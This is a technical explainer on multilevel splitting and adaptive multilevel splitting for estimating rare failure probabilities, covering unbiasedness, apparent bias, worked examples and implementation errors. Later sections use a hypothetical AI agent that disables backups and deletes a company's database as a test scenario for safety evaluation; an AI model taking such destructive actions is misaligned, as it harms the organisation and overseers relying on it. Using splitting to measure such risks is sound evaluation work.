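# Apparent bias in multilevel splitting: when the score misses the main route to failure

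## How multilevel splitting estimates a rare failure

Multilevel splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of an event so rare that ordinary simulation would almost never produce it. The method simulates many random histories of a system, copies the ones that come closest to the event, drops the rest, and continues each copy independently. A formula then corrects for the copying. *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particles that pass through nuclear shielding, and notes that Kahn and Harris credited von Neumann with the idea. Researchers have rediscovered it many times since, for instance to study lost packets in telecommunications and the shapes of polymer chains. The survey *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) also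 mentions an air traffic model in which splitting estimates how often two aircraft come too close to each other.

The estimate is correct on average, but under some conditions almost every run gives a value that is too low, sometimes by orders of magnitude. These low values are similar to one another, so the estimate looks precise. The underestimates result from how the method chooses which histories to copy.

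### Why plain sampling fails

Most of the literature considers a system that moves in random steps, each depending only on the system's current state (a Markov chain). The system starts near a safe region, A, and nearly always returns to A quickly. Very rarely, it reaches a failure region, B, first. The goal is to estimate p, the probability of reaching B before A. For a telecommunications switch, A might be the empty queue and B the overflowing buffer. In molecular simulation, A and B are two stable arrangements of the same atoms, and "failure" just means moving from A to B.

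Plain sampling simulates N whole trajectories, counts those that end in B, and divides the count by N. Its relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p, is about 1/√(Np). If p is one in a billion, a billion trajectories yield one failure on average, and about 37 per cent of the time they yield none. A relative error of 10 per cent requires 100 billion trajectories. A million trajectories, which may be all that a slow simulator allows, would give an estimate of zero 999 times in 1,000.

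### Splitting at fixed levels

Splitting breaks the one tiny probability into several moderate ones. The analyst first chooses a score, a function that rates how near each state is to failure; the literature also says importance function or reaction coordinate. Levels are thresholds of the score, z₁ < z₂ < … < z_m, and in the simplest version the last of them marks the edge of the failure region. A trajectory cannot reach a higher level without having passed the lower ones, so the probabilities multiply:

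p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m

Here p₁ is the probability of reaching the first level before returning to safety, and each later p_i is the probability that a trajectory that has reached level i−1 will reach level i before returning to safety. If there are nine stages and each has a probability of one in ten, their product is one in a billion, but each stage's probability is easy to measure.

The procedure is short. Start N₀ trajectories. When a trajectory enters level i for the first time, replace it with R_i copies, and let each copy continue from that point with its own random numbers. End any trajectory that returns to safety. If N_m trajectories finally reach failure, the estimate is

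p̂ = N_m / (N₀ × R₁ × R₂ × … × R_{m−1})

that is, the final hits divided by the number of starts times the product of the splitting factors. One complete execution of this procedure is a run, and it produces one estimate. The trajectories that a run carries along together are its replicas.

In an example with two levels below failure and a splitting factor of 10 at each, the analyst starts 1,000 trajectories, and 100 reach the first level. Each of these is split into 10, which makes 1,000 copies. Of these, 80 reach the second level and are split into 800, and 40 of the 800 reach failure. The estimate is 40 / (1,000 × 10 × 10), or 0.0004. Multiplying the success rates of the three stages, 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.05, gives the same answer. The run simulated 2,800 trajectory segments, and 2,800 plain trajectories would have produced about one failure. But the 40 hits give a less precise estimate than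 40 independent failures would, because many of them descend from the same few trajectories and share their early history.

*A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) gives a still smaller example, with a single starting path, two intermediate levels and a splitting factor of three. Two of the first three copies reach the second level, and five of the six copies made there reach the target, so the formula gives 5/9. If the target is rare, 5/9 is far too high as an estimate of p, but most starting paths end before reaching the first level and contribute zero. The mean over all starting paths equals p.

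If the splitting factors are too high, the number of copies grows very quickly, and if they are too low, the population dies out before it gets near failure. A factor of about 1/p_i keeps the population steady, but the analyst does not know p_i beforehand. Fixed effort is a common alternative that holds the number of trajectories per stage constant and draws each stage's starting points at random from the trajectories that reached the level. L'Ecuyer and colleagues usually prefer it for real applications because it is less sensitive to bad settings.

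The same survey uses an idealised calculation to show how much splitting can reduce the variance. The failure probability p is 10⁻²⁰, and the way to failure is divided into 20 stages, each with a success probability of one in ten and 1,000 trajectories. If the stage estimates were independent, the variance of the result would be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴¹, compared with 10⁻²³ for plain sampling with 1,000 trajectories. The typical error would be about 40 per cent of p with splitting and hundreds of millions of times p with plain sampling. Under the same assumptions, the best success probability per stage is e⁻², or about 0.135, so a one-in-a-billion event needs roughly ten levels.

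L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that this setting is not realistic. The independence assumption is the problem, because the chance of getting from one level to the next generally depends on the state in which a trajectory enters the level, and the entry states at later levels descend from those at earlier ones. A run that enters the first level in states unlikely to lead to failure carries that disadvantage through every later stage.

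### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Spacing the levels well requires probabilities that are not known in advance. Adaptive multilevel splitting (AMS), which Cérou and Guyader introduced in the mid-2000s, therefore sets the levels during the run, from the scores of the current replicas. The analyst supplies a score, the number of replicas n, the minimum number k to replace at each iteration, and a last level beyond which the run stops. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) gives a version that works essentially as follows.

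1. Simulate n trajectories from the starting state, each until it returns to safety or fails.
2. Record the highest score that each replica attained anywhere along its path, and rank the replicas by it. The k-th lowest of these maxima becomes the current level.
3. If the current level lies above the last level, stop.
4. Otherwise discard every replica whose highest score does not exceed the current level. This removes k replicas, or more if several have the same maximum.
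5. For each discarded replica, pick one of the survivors at random. Copy its path up to the first moment at which its score exceeds the current level, and simulate the rest afresh.
6. Multiply the weight of the run, which starts at 1, by (n−k)/n, and go back to step 2. If ties have raised the number of discarded replicas to K, the factor is (n−K)/n.

For example, with four replicas and k = 2, the algorithm removes the two lowest-scoring replicas, replaces them with branches of the other two, and reduces the weight from 1 to 1/2. The factor (n−k)/n is the share of replicas that got past the current level, so it corresponds to the success rate of a stage in fixed-level splitting.

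When the run stops, its estimate is the weight times the share of the n replicas that reached failure. This share is needed because a replica can score above the last level without failing. In one run that Bréhier and colleagues show, all 20 replicas had passed the last level but only 6 had reached the failure region, so the final factor was 6/20. If all replicas end up with the same highest score before any has passed the last level, no survivor is left to copy. The population is then extinct, and the run returns an estimate of zero.

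With n = 100 and k = 1, each iteration multiplies the weight by 0.99, so the weight falls to one in a billion after about 2,060 iterations. The run simulates 100 full trajectories and about 2,060 partial ones, whereas plain sampling would need a billion trajectories to produce one failure on average.

### The score and the committor

Bréhier and colleagues require only that the AMS score put the whole failure region above the last level. The score can be the distance from the starting region, closeness to the failure region, or a single coordinate of the state.

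These choices differ in which states they treat as equivalent. Suppose that two states both have a score of 5, but the first leads to failure once in 100 attempts and the second once in 100,000. The algorithm cannot distinguish them, so it is equally likely to copy a survivor in either state, even though a copy of the first contributes, on average, a thousand times as much to the estimate. If most trajectories reach score 5 in the second state, a run may contain no replicas in the first.

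The committor, which is the probability q(x) of reaching failure from state x before returning to safety, does not have this defect. It is 0 in the safe region and 1 in the failure region. When the committor is the score, two states with the same score have the same chance of failure, so it does not matter which of them the algorithm copies. For fixed levels, L'Ecuyer and colleagues cite a similar result by Garvels, Kroese and van Ommeren, that the score should make the chance of reaching the next level equal for all the states in which a trajectory can enter the current one.

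The choice of score matters most when the system can get from its start to failure by more than one distinct route. Bréhier and colleagues recommend a score that keeps the mix of routes, among the trajectories that have reached a given level, roughly the same from one level to the next. They name a score close to the committor as a good candidate.

In practice the committor is unknown. Its value at the starting state is p itself, so knowing it would make the simulation unnecessary. For systems that follow stochastic differential equations, the committor is the solution of a partial differential equation. But Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018) observe in *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* that deterministic methods can generally solve such equations only when the system has few dimensions. The analyst therefore uses a substitute based on physical intuition or earlier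 simulations. Bréhier and colleagues suggest updating the score from one run of AMS to the next so that it approaches the committor. This is sensible if the early runs have visited the states that matter, but data from one route carry little information about the chance of failure along another.

### Why the average is right for every score

A poor score does not shift the average of the estimates. Bréhier and colleagues prove that a correctly built AMS algorithm satisfies

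E(p̂) = p for every score, every number of replicas n and every k

where p̂ is the estimate from one run and E denotes its average over infinitely many runs. An estimator with this property is unbiased. Earlier proofs had covered an idealised version of AMS in which the score is the committor, which left out nearly every case of practical interest. "Correctly built" refers mainly to the treatment of ties and to the exact point at which a copy branches off. The qualification has some history behind it, since L'Ecuyer and colleagues still described the early adaptive algorithm of Cérou and Guyader as biased.

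It is easiest to see why the score does not affect the expected estimate when the levels are fixed. Suppose a trajectory with weight w enters a level in state x. It will fail with probability q(x), so on average it adds w × q(x) to the estimate. If the algorithm replaces it with R copies, each with weight w/R, every copy also fails with probability q(x), so on average they add R × (w/R) × q(x) = w × q(x) in total. The expected contribution is therefore unchanged, wherever x lies and whatever rule led the algorithm to split there.

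In AMS, discarding and copying together preserve the same balance. The discarded replicas have already returned to safety without failing, so removing them does not reduce the count of failures. Each of the n−k surviving replicas has on average n/(n−k) descendants, counting itself, and its weight is multiplied by (n−k)/n, so the two factors cancel. A new continuation from the branching point has the same chance of failure as the original had at that point.

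AMS takes its levels from the trajectories it is about to copy, but it places each level without using information about which replicas will later fail. Using that information would bias the estimate. Whether the current level lies at or below a given score depends only on the parts of the trajectories up to the moment they first exceed that score, not on what happens to a survivor afterwards. Bréhier and colleagues formalize this with a martingale, a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value always equals the present one. Their martingale is the expected value of the estimate given everything that has determined the algorithm's choices so far. It starts at p, and by Doob's optional stopping theorem its expected value is still p at the random iteration when the run ends.

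A numerical experiment also tested the result on a particle that moves along a line and drifts towards safety. With between 10 and 200 replicas, several values of k and six million runs for each setting, the average estimates all fell between 3.596 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.60 × 10⁻⁴, which matched plain sampling from 600 million trajectories. In a harder version of the problem, the averages were all about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At that probability, 600 million plain trajectories would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including at least one failure. Every increasing score ranks replicas on a line in the same order, so the experiment tests the claim about n and k but not the effect of the choice of score.

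The theorem is about the mean of the estimates and does not limit how far a typical run's estimate can be from that mean. The mean can be exactly p even if one run in 100,000 returns a very large value and all the others return a small one.

### The term "apparent bias"

Apparent bias occurs when an unbiased estimator looks biased because the sample lacks the rare runs that raise its average to the true value. Enough further runs will remove apparent bias, but no number of runs will remove true bias, which is an error in the estimator's expected value.

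The term "apparent bias" comes from importance sampling, a method that simulates the system under altered probabilities that make failure common, then reweights each trajectory to correct for the change. Devetsikiotis and Townsend apparently coined it for an effect that can arise when the probabilities are altered too much. Glasserman and colleagues applied the term to splitting in 1998, when they proved that splitting estimates behave the same way if the intermediate levels do not fit the most likely path to failure.

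## Why an unbiased estimate can usually come out too low

Splitting copies every trajectory that reaches a level, in whatever state the trajectory enters it. Glasserman and colleagues argue that the copies are well placed only if the most likely way to reach the level is also the most likely way to reach failure. Suppose that nearly all trajectories that reach an intermediate level enter it near a state x, but most of those that eventually fail enter it near a different state, b. Nearly all the copies then start near x. Copies that started near b would fail far more often, but few trajectories enter the level there, and in many runs none do.

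When the score is the committor, the trajectories that go on to fail enter the level in the same places as the others, so this mismatch does not arise.

### A worked example with two routes

Suppose a system can fail by an ordinary route or a hidden one, and both routes cross a single intermediate level. The following numbers are illustrative.

| | Ordinary route | Hidden route | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
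| Probability of reaching the level | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.10001 |
| Probability of failing from there | 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 | about 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Probability of failing by this route | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Share of all entries to the level | 99.99% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Share of all failures | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The true failure probability p is 5 × 10⁻⁶. Four in five failures take the hidden route, but only one in 10,000 of the trajectories that reach the level gets there by that route.

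A run starts 1,000 trajectories and makes 10,000 copies of each one that reaches the level. Few analysts would make so many copies at once, but four successive levels with a splitting factor of 10 would produce as many. The estimate is the number of failures divided by 10⁷ (1,000 × 10,000).

About 100 of the 1,000 starts reach the level by the ordinary route. They produce a million copies, of which about 10 fail, so the ordinary route contributes about 10/10⁷ = 10⁻⁶ to the estimate. This contribution varies from run to run. If exactly 100 starts reached the level this way, the number of failures would have a variance of about 10. The number of starts that do so also varies, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and since each adds 0.1 failures on average, this raises the variance by 0.9. The number of failures therefore has a standard deviation of √10.9, or about 3.3, and the contribution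 has a standard deviation of about a third of 10⁻⁶.

The probability that none of the 1,000 starts reaches the level by the hidden route is (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99. So about 99 per cent of runs contain only the ordinary route, and their estimates are about a fifth of the true probability. In the other 1 per cent, one trajectory (very rarely two) reaches the level by the hidden route, and about 4,000 of its 10,000 copies fail. Adding the usual 10 failures from the ordinary route gives an estimate of 4,010/10⁷, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 80 times the true probability.

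The average is still right:

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 4.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

But almost no run gives an estimate close to 5 × 10⁻⁶. That estimate requires about 50 failures. A run without a hidden entry has 10 on average, and a run with a hidden entry has thousands.

Over all possible runs, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, or eight times p. Among runs that contain only the ordinary route, it is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, 120 times smaller. An analyst who does ten runs has a 90 per cent chance that all ten contain only the ordinary route. In that case, their average will be close to 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 10 per cent, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval will extend from roughly 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, although the true value, p, is more than four times the upper limit.

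If one of the ten runs does contain a hidden entry, its estimate will be about 400 times as high as the others, and the average of the ten will be about eight times too high. The analyst may mistake the high value for a programming error. Discarding it would turn apparent bias into true bias, because the average over many runs is correct only if such runs are included.

Plain sampling would be more likely to find the hidden route. A million plain trajectories would produce five failures on average, four of them by the hidden route, and would miss that route only 2 per cent of the time. The splitting run also simulates about a million pieces of trajectory, yet it misses the hidden route 99 per cent of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair to splitting, because a continuation starts at the level and so takes less computation than a whole trajectory. If it takes a tenth as much, the splitting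 run uses the same computation as about 100,000 plain trajectories, which would still include a failure by the hidden route about a third of the time. For the same total computation, the two methods would be equally likely to find the hidden route only if a continuation took about 0.2 per cent as much computation as a whole trajectory.

### The theorem on apparent bias

Theorem 2 of Glasserman and colleagues generalises the example. It concerns a family of problems in which failure becomes rarer and rarer. Take an intermediate level, number j, and let H be some set of states on it, such as those in which the hidden route enters. The theorem has three conditions:

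- The probability P(H) that a trajectory enters the level in H tends to zero.
- Among the trajectories that fail, the share that entered the level in H tends to some β greater than zero.
- The number of starts N₀ tends to infinity, but slowly enough that N₀ × R₁ × … × R_{j−1} × P(H) tends to zero.

The product in the last condition is the expected number of replicas that enter H. N₀ is the total number of starts in the whole simulation, so the theorem also applies to an average over many runs. Under these conditions, the probability that no replica enters H tends to one. When none does, the expected estimate is at most (1 − β)p in the limit.

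The first of the proof's two steps uses Markov's inequality, which states that a nonnegative quantity reaches c times its mean with probability at most 1/c. The probability of at least one entry into H is therefore at most the expected number of entries. Since that expected number tends to zero, the probability of no entry tends to one.

The second step divides the estimate into the part from failures that passed through H and the part from all other failures. Each part is an unbiased estimate of its own share of p, so the second part has mean (1 − β)p in the limit. If no replica enters H, the first part is zero and the second part is the whole estimate. The mean of the second part over these cases is at most its overall mean divided by their probability. That probability tends to one, so restricting to these cases can raise the mean only slightly.

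How far the estimate falls short depends on β. If β is 1, practically all failures pass through H, and the expected estimate in a simulation that never enters H becomes a vanishing fraction of p. By Markov's inequality again, the estimate then falls below any fixed fraction of p with probability tending to one. For smaller β the theorem supports a weaker claim, because the other routes still contribute their share. In the example, β is 0.8, the expected number of hidden entries per run is 0.01, and the usual estimate is too low by a factor of five.

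The third condition includes only the splitting factors before the level. Extra copies at the level or beyond it cannot produce an entry into H, and only make the estimate for the other routes more precise. If the example used a million copies per entry instead of 10,000, the runs with only the ordinary route would agree with each other to within about 10 per cent instead of a third. They would still make up 99 per cent of all runs, and their estimates would still be a fifth of the true value.

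More starts help. Suppose the analyst uses the same million pieces of trajectory for 500,000 starts and only 10 copies per entry. A run then contains five hidden entries on average and misses the hidden route less than 1 per cent of the time. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 800 per cent of p to about 39 per cent. But a million plain trajectories would give 45 per cent, so splitting has lost nearly all its advantage.

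The theorem assumes fixed levels, but AMS has the same weakness because it also discards and copies replicas by score alone. Bréhier and colleagues attribute the large fluctuations in their two-route experiments to the mechanism that Glasserman and colleagues described.

### How much efficiency a mismatch costs

Theorem 1 deals with the loss of efficiency. Its setting is a fixed number of levels, each of which becomes harder to reach from the one before, as in models of fault-tolerant computers whose components fail less and less often. Take one intermediate level, which trajectories reach with probability p₁ and from which they fail with average probability p₂, so that p = p₁ × p₂. For a run with N₀ starts and R copies per entry, the relative variance, which is the variance of the estimate divided by p², works out as

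(1/N₀) × [1/(Rp) + (1 − 1/R) × D/p₁ − 1]

The quantity D measures how unequal the states on the level are. It is the average of the squared failure probability over all entries, divided by p₂². Let q(x) be the share of all entries that occur in state x, and f(x) the share of failing trajectories that entered there. Then D can also be written as

D = Σ f(x)²/q(x)

where the sum runs over the states in which trajectories enter the level. If f and q are the same, as they are when the committor is the score, D has its minimum value, 1.

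In part 2 of the theorem, Glasserman and colleagues suppose that for some state x, q(x) tends to zero while f(x) stays above some positive constant. Trajectories then hardly ever enter the level at x, but at least a fixed share of those that fail have done so. Under this condition D tends to infinity, because it is at least as large as f(x)²/q(x), which is one of the terms in its sum. In the worked example, the hidden route contributes 0.8²/0.0001 = 6,400 to D and the ordinary route only 0.04.

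No failure probability exceeds 1, so D cannot exceed 1/p₂. At that value, D/p₁ equals 1/p, the relative variance of a single plain trajectory. Two-level splitting therefore needs, at worst, about the same order of work as plain sampling, provided that the splitting factor R is around 1/p₁. At best, when p₁ and p₂ are equal and D is bounded, the work grows like 1/√p instead of 1/p.

High variance can occur with little apparent bias. A route with 1 per cent of the failures and one in 100 million of the entries would add 10,000 to D, making the variance very large, but the estimate from a run that missed this route would be only 1 per cent too low. The usual estimate is far off only if the run misses a route that accounts for a large share of the failures.

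Glasserman and colleagues also treat problems in which the number of levels grows, such as the overflow of an ever larger buffer. Suppose that p shrinks like e^(−cn), where n is the number of levels, and that each intermediate level is a scaled-down copy of the edge of the failure region. A trajectory then reaches the halfway level with a probability that shrinks like e^(−cn/2). Suppose also that the probability of reaching the part of that level where the main route to failure enters shrinks like e^(−an). If a is greater than c/2, entries by the main route become exponentially rare among all entries, and the work needed for a given relative precision grows exponentially with n, even with the best splitting factor. Efficiency therefore requires that entries by the main route not become exponentially rare at any intermediate level. One of their queueing networks shows that meeting this requirement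 does not guarantee efficiency.

These theorems imply that splitting requires a detailed analysis of how the rare event happens. It had seemed not to, which had looked like an advantage over importance sampling. In importance sampling, the corresponding problem comes from trajectories that are very unlikely under the altered probabilities but carry very large weights when they occur. Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation: A Large Deviation Approach*, note that the resulting instability may not show in the data until the sample is massive. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyse how importance sampling behaves when the altered probabilities are not optimal and how large a sample it then needs, and propose new diagnostics.

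### The smaller skew that remains under an ideal score

More than half of all runs give an estimate that is too low, even when the score is the committor and no route is missed. This happens because the estimate is a product of many random factors, which makes its distribution lopsided.

AMS with n replicas and k = 1 has an exact solution in the idealised case, where the score is the committor and each new replica is an independent draw from the trajectories that exceed the current level. As *Moving Particles* (2014) sets out, the number of iterations J then follows a Poisson distribution with mean n × ln(1/p). The estimate is (1 − 1/n)^J. Its mean is exactly p, and its relative variance is p^(−1/n) − 1, close to the smallest any unbiased estimator could achieve in this setting.

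In the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion failure and 100 replicas, a run gives the correct answer if it stops after about 2,062 iterations. But the mean number of iterations is 2,072, so the median estimate is about 10 per cent too low. The mean estimate is still correct, because stopping 100 iterations early raises the estimate by more than stopping 100 iterations late lowers it.

Bréhier and colleagues describe what happens if the failure becomes rarer as the number of replicas grows, with p = e^(−σ²n) for a fixed σ. The ratio of the estimate to the truth then approaches a log-normal distribution:

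p̂/p → exp(σZ − σ²/2)

where Z is a standard normal variable. The mean of this distribution is 1, but its median is e^(−σ²/2), which is always smaller. For a given p and n, σ² is ln(1/p)/n. The following values are for a failure probability of one in a billion.

| Replicas | σ | Median estimate divided by p | Share of runs below p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 59% |
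| 10 | 1.44 | 0.35 | 76% |

Using more replicas reliably reduces this skew. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, proves that for a fixed p the probability of an error of any given size falls exponentially as n grows, and faster than it does with n plain trajectories. The rate is the same for every k. The proof applies only to the idealised case, and Bréhier acknowledges that practical simulations can rarely draw new replicas in the way it requires.

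In the ideal case, the scatter between runs also shows how large the skew is. The logarithm of the estimate has a variance of about σ², which also determines how far the median lies below the mean. If the estimates scatter by a third around their mean, the median is about 5 per cent too low. In the two-route example, runs that contain only the ordinary route also scatter by a third, but their estimates are 80 per cent too low. Their scatter does not reflect the missing route, so a correction based on the log-normal formula would recover almost none of the shortfall.

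### What unbiasedness does guarantee

An unbiased estimate that cannot be negative does provide a lower bound on the failure probability, whatever the score. Markov's inequality limits how often such an estimate can be much too high. For any α between 0 and 1,

P(p̂ ≥ p/α) ≤ α

So with probability at least 1 − α, the estimate p̂ is below p/α, or equivalently, p is greater than α × p̂. With α = 0.05, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ gives a 95 per cent lower confidence bound of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for p.

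In the two-route example, this bound is correct in the 99 per cent of runs that contain only the ordinary route. In the other 1 per cent, the estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ gives a lower bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the true value of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The bound therefore fails in about 1 per cent of runs, well within the 5 per cent allowed.

*Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter, 2012) applies this method to a different problem, computing the probability of a set of observations in a belief network (a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities). The usual bounds for such problems require a number of samples inversely proportional to the probability, which means about 10¹⁹ samples for a probability below 10⁻²⁰. Markov's inequality holds even for a single sample, but it doesn't guarantee how close the bound is to the true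 probability.

Several independent runs can tighten the bound considerably. Gogate and colleagues take the smallest of k estimates and multiply it by a factor a below 1. The result exceeds p only if all k estimates reach p/a, which has a probability of at most aᵏ. For ten runs at 95 per cent confidence, a can be as large as 0.74. If the ten runs in the example all contain only the ordinary route and the smallest estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the lower bound on p is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. The simple version, applied to the average of the same runs, gives only 5 × 10⁻⁸. However, the smallest estimate tends to fall as the number of runs grows, and if any run goes extinct and returns zero, the bound is zero too.

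Unbiasedness provides no corresponding upper bound. Suppose instead that the hidden route in the example always leads to failure, and that trajectories reach the level by it with a small probability h. A run of 1,000 starts misses this route with probability (1 − h)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when h is 0.003. A run that misses the route produces the same output as before, with about 10 failures and an estimate of about 10⁻⁶. At 95 per cent confidence, such a run therefore cannot rule out a failure probability just under 0.003, or about 3,000 times the estimate.

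A thousand plain trajectories without a failure would give the same upper limit, and further copies beyond the level do not lower it. The usual confidence interval has a much lower upper end, but its width is calculated from the scatter of the observed runs, which is too small whenever the sample lacks the rare high estimates. A tighter upper limit requires an assumption about the chance of failure from states that no replica has entered.

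## Errors that are real bias and do not shrink with more runs

The proof that splitting is correct on average holds only if the program follows the algorithm exactly. A program that does not can produce estimates that agree with one another and are often far too low, as in apparent bias, but more runs will not correct them.

### Failures that score below the last level

AMS requires every failure state to score above the last level. Bréhier and colleagues explain that this condition lets the algorithm ignore the replicas it has discarded. If the condition holds, a replica whose highest score is below the last level cannot have failed, so deleting it loses no failures. If some failure states score below that level, the algorithm also deletes replicas that have failed.

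Suppose testers want to estimate the probability that an AI agent deletes a company's database. They expect the agent to find the administrator's password, log in to the server, switch off the backups and then delete the data. Their score counts how many of these four steps the agent has completed, and the last level is 3. The agent deletes the database by this route with probability 10⁻⁶. With probability 10⁻⁴, it instead starts by running a faulty clean-up script that deletes the database before any of the four steps. The true failure probability is therefore 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

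A run with 100 replicas begins with 100 whole trajectories, so about one run in 100 simulates a deletion by the script. The replica with the deletion has a score of 0, and the algorithm discards it at the first iteration. A million runs would simulate about 10,000 such deletions and discard them all. The average estimate from those runs would be close to 10⁻⁶, about 100 times too low.

The general form of the AMS estimator in Bréhier and colleagues' paper corrects this error by also adding the weights of discarded replicas. A replica discarded at the first iteration keeps its initial weight of 1/100, and one run in 100 contains a deletion by the script, so the correction adds the missing 10⁻⁴ to the average. The average is also correct if every failure state has a score above the last level, whatever steps the agent has completed. With either correction, 99 per cent of runs still contain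 no deletion by the script and return about 10⁻⁶, so the correction replaces the true bias with apparent bias.

With fixed levels, trajectories that skip a level can cause a similar error. The formula for the estimate assumes a split at every level. If an agent completes two milestones in one step and jumps straight to the second level, the program must therefore make R₁ × R₂ copies of the trajectory. If it makes only R₂, the estimate underweights failures that descend from this trajectory by a factor of R₁. AMS avoids this error because a branch can start where its parent landed, even if that is far above the current level.

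### Tied replicas

Several replicas often have the same maximum score. This can happen even when the score is continuous, because a new branch may start at its parent's highest point and then fall back. Bréhier and Lelièvre note that such ties have a non-zero probability in any Markov chain and that the algorithm has to allow for them.

The AMS steps correctly discard every replica at or below the current level together and branch only from those strictly above it. To show the effect of breaking this rule, Bréhier and colleagues ran two faulty variants on their particle that moves along a line. Both variants discard exactly k replicas, even if more are tied at the current level. The first branches only from replicas strictly above the level. The second also branches from tied replicas, and starts each branch at the first state at or above the level. Each average below is over six million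 runs with 100 replicas and k = 1.

| Rule for ties | Average when p is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Average when p is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 3.597 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.205 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Discard exactly k | 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.40 × 10⁻¹² |
| Discard exactly k, and also branch from tied replicas | 3.257 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.05 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The worst average is 86 times too low, yet its 95 per cent confidence interval is only 1.35 × 10⁻¹² to 1.45 × 10⁻¹². The variant that produced it is wrong by only a factor of two on the easier problem, so a test on a fairly common failure can greatly understate the error on a rare one.

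Bréhier and colleagues chose a large time step to make the bias easy to see, and the bias disappears as the step shrinks to zero. Testers of an AI agent cannot shrink the step, because the agent acts in whole turns. Their scores are also likely to count whole milestones, which makes ties far more common. A score from 0 to 10 then has only 11 possible values, so with 100 replicas nearly every iteration involves a tie.

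Suppose that 70 of 100 replicas stop at milestone 2 and 30 go further. The correct rule discards all 70 at once and multiplies the weight by 0.30. A program that discards them one at a time, and branches only from the other 30, multiplies the weight by 0.99 seventy times, which gives a factor of 0.49. If a program also branches from the replicas that stopped at milestone 2, many of the new branches stop there too. If each new branch has a 30 per cent chance of going further, this second program needs about 233 iterations to get every replica past the milestone, and the factor is 0.10. Over ten such milestones, the true probability is 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. The first program's estimate is about 150 times too high, and the second's is tens of thousands of times too low.

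Errors in both directions also follow from an example in Walter's *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (2015). About 60 per cent of trajectories never rise above their starting score, and the true probability is 0.068. Three corrected estimators each averaged 0.068 over 10,000 runs. Walter's iteration counts imply that the uncorrected formula would give about 0.094 if new replicas must score strictly above the tied value, and about 0.037 if they may equal it.

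Bréhier and colleagues attribute the low averages of their faulty variants to extra iterations, each of which reduces the weight. This explanation fits the variant that branches from tied replicas, but not the one that discards ties one at a time and branches only from higher replicas, which should by itself raise the estimate. The direction of the error is therefore weak evidence of its cause.

The correct rule gives widely scattered estimates when few replicas pass a milestone, although their average remains correct. If each of 100 replicas has a 1 per cent chance of passing, none passes in 37 per cent of runs, and those runs go extinct and return zero.

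A finer score reduces this problem. In *Hash-augmented adaptive multilevel splitting Monte Carlo algorithm for accurate estimation*, Golikov, Sukhov and colleagues (2026) break ties between equal scores with a hash, a number computed from the state that behaves as if it were random. They developed the algorithm for permutation tests, which measure how often a random relabelling of the data gives a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The theorem on unbiasedness covers every score, so a hash of the agent's state could also break ties between milestones. This would make the levels finer, but the hash contains no information about which states are closer to failure.

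### Incomplete restarts

The proof also requires each new branch to continue exactly as the real system would from the branching point. If a program copies the parent's path only up to the last state before the level, its estimates will usually be too low, because some branches never cross the level but are weighted as if they had.

The copied state must include everything that affects what happens next. For a particle, position may be enough. For an AI agent, the state includes the transcript, the files it has changed, any running programs, and the condition of outside services such as a mail server or a database. If failure depends on earlier events, for example if it means ignoring a third warning, the state must also include the number of warnings ignored so far.

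The same requirement arises in model checking, which tests whether a model of a system has a given property. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) describes a splitting method that saves the state of the model together with the state of a monitor for the property. Sending both states over a slow connection can take orders of magnitude longer than running a short local simulation. Saving and restoring an agent's whole environment may also be slow, which makes it tempting to restore only the transcript.

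Suppose an agent has saved a password to a file and, from this point, fails 1 per cent of the time. The program restores the transcript but not the file, and the copies fail only 0.2 per cent of the time. With fixed levels, where every continuation starts from a restored copy, the average estimate is a fifth of the true value. An incomplete restart can also make failure more likely, for instance if the transcript mentions a backup that the restored system lacks. A related error occurs when copies share a live outside service, because one copy may delete a record that another needs.

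Each branch also needs fresh random numbers. If a branch reuses its parent's, or if the test software stores the model's replies and reuses them, the branch repeats its parent's path. With fixed levels, this does not change the average estimate, because each copy still has the correct chance of failing. But all copies of a trajectory fail or survive together, so splitting gains nothing over plain sampling. In AMS, every branch ends with the same highest score as its parent, and the run goes extinct unless one of the original trajectories passed the last level, so the estimate is usually zero.

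### Splitting inputs instead of trajectories

Some studies apply splitting to a system's inputs. The analyst draws these at random from a distribution, and a fixed function scores each one. An input has no later steps to simulate again, so a copy would always have the same score as the original. The algorithm therefore changes each copy with a Markov chain, a sequence of small random moves, and rejects any move to a score below the current level. The chain must leave the distribution of inputs above that level unchanged.

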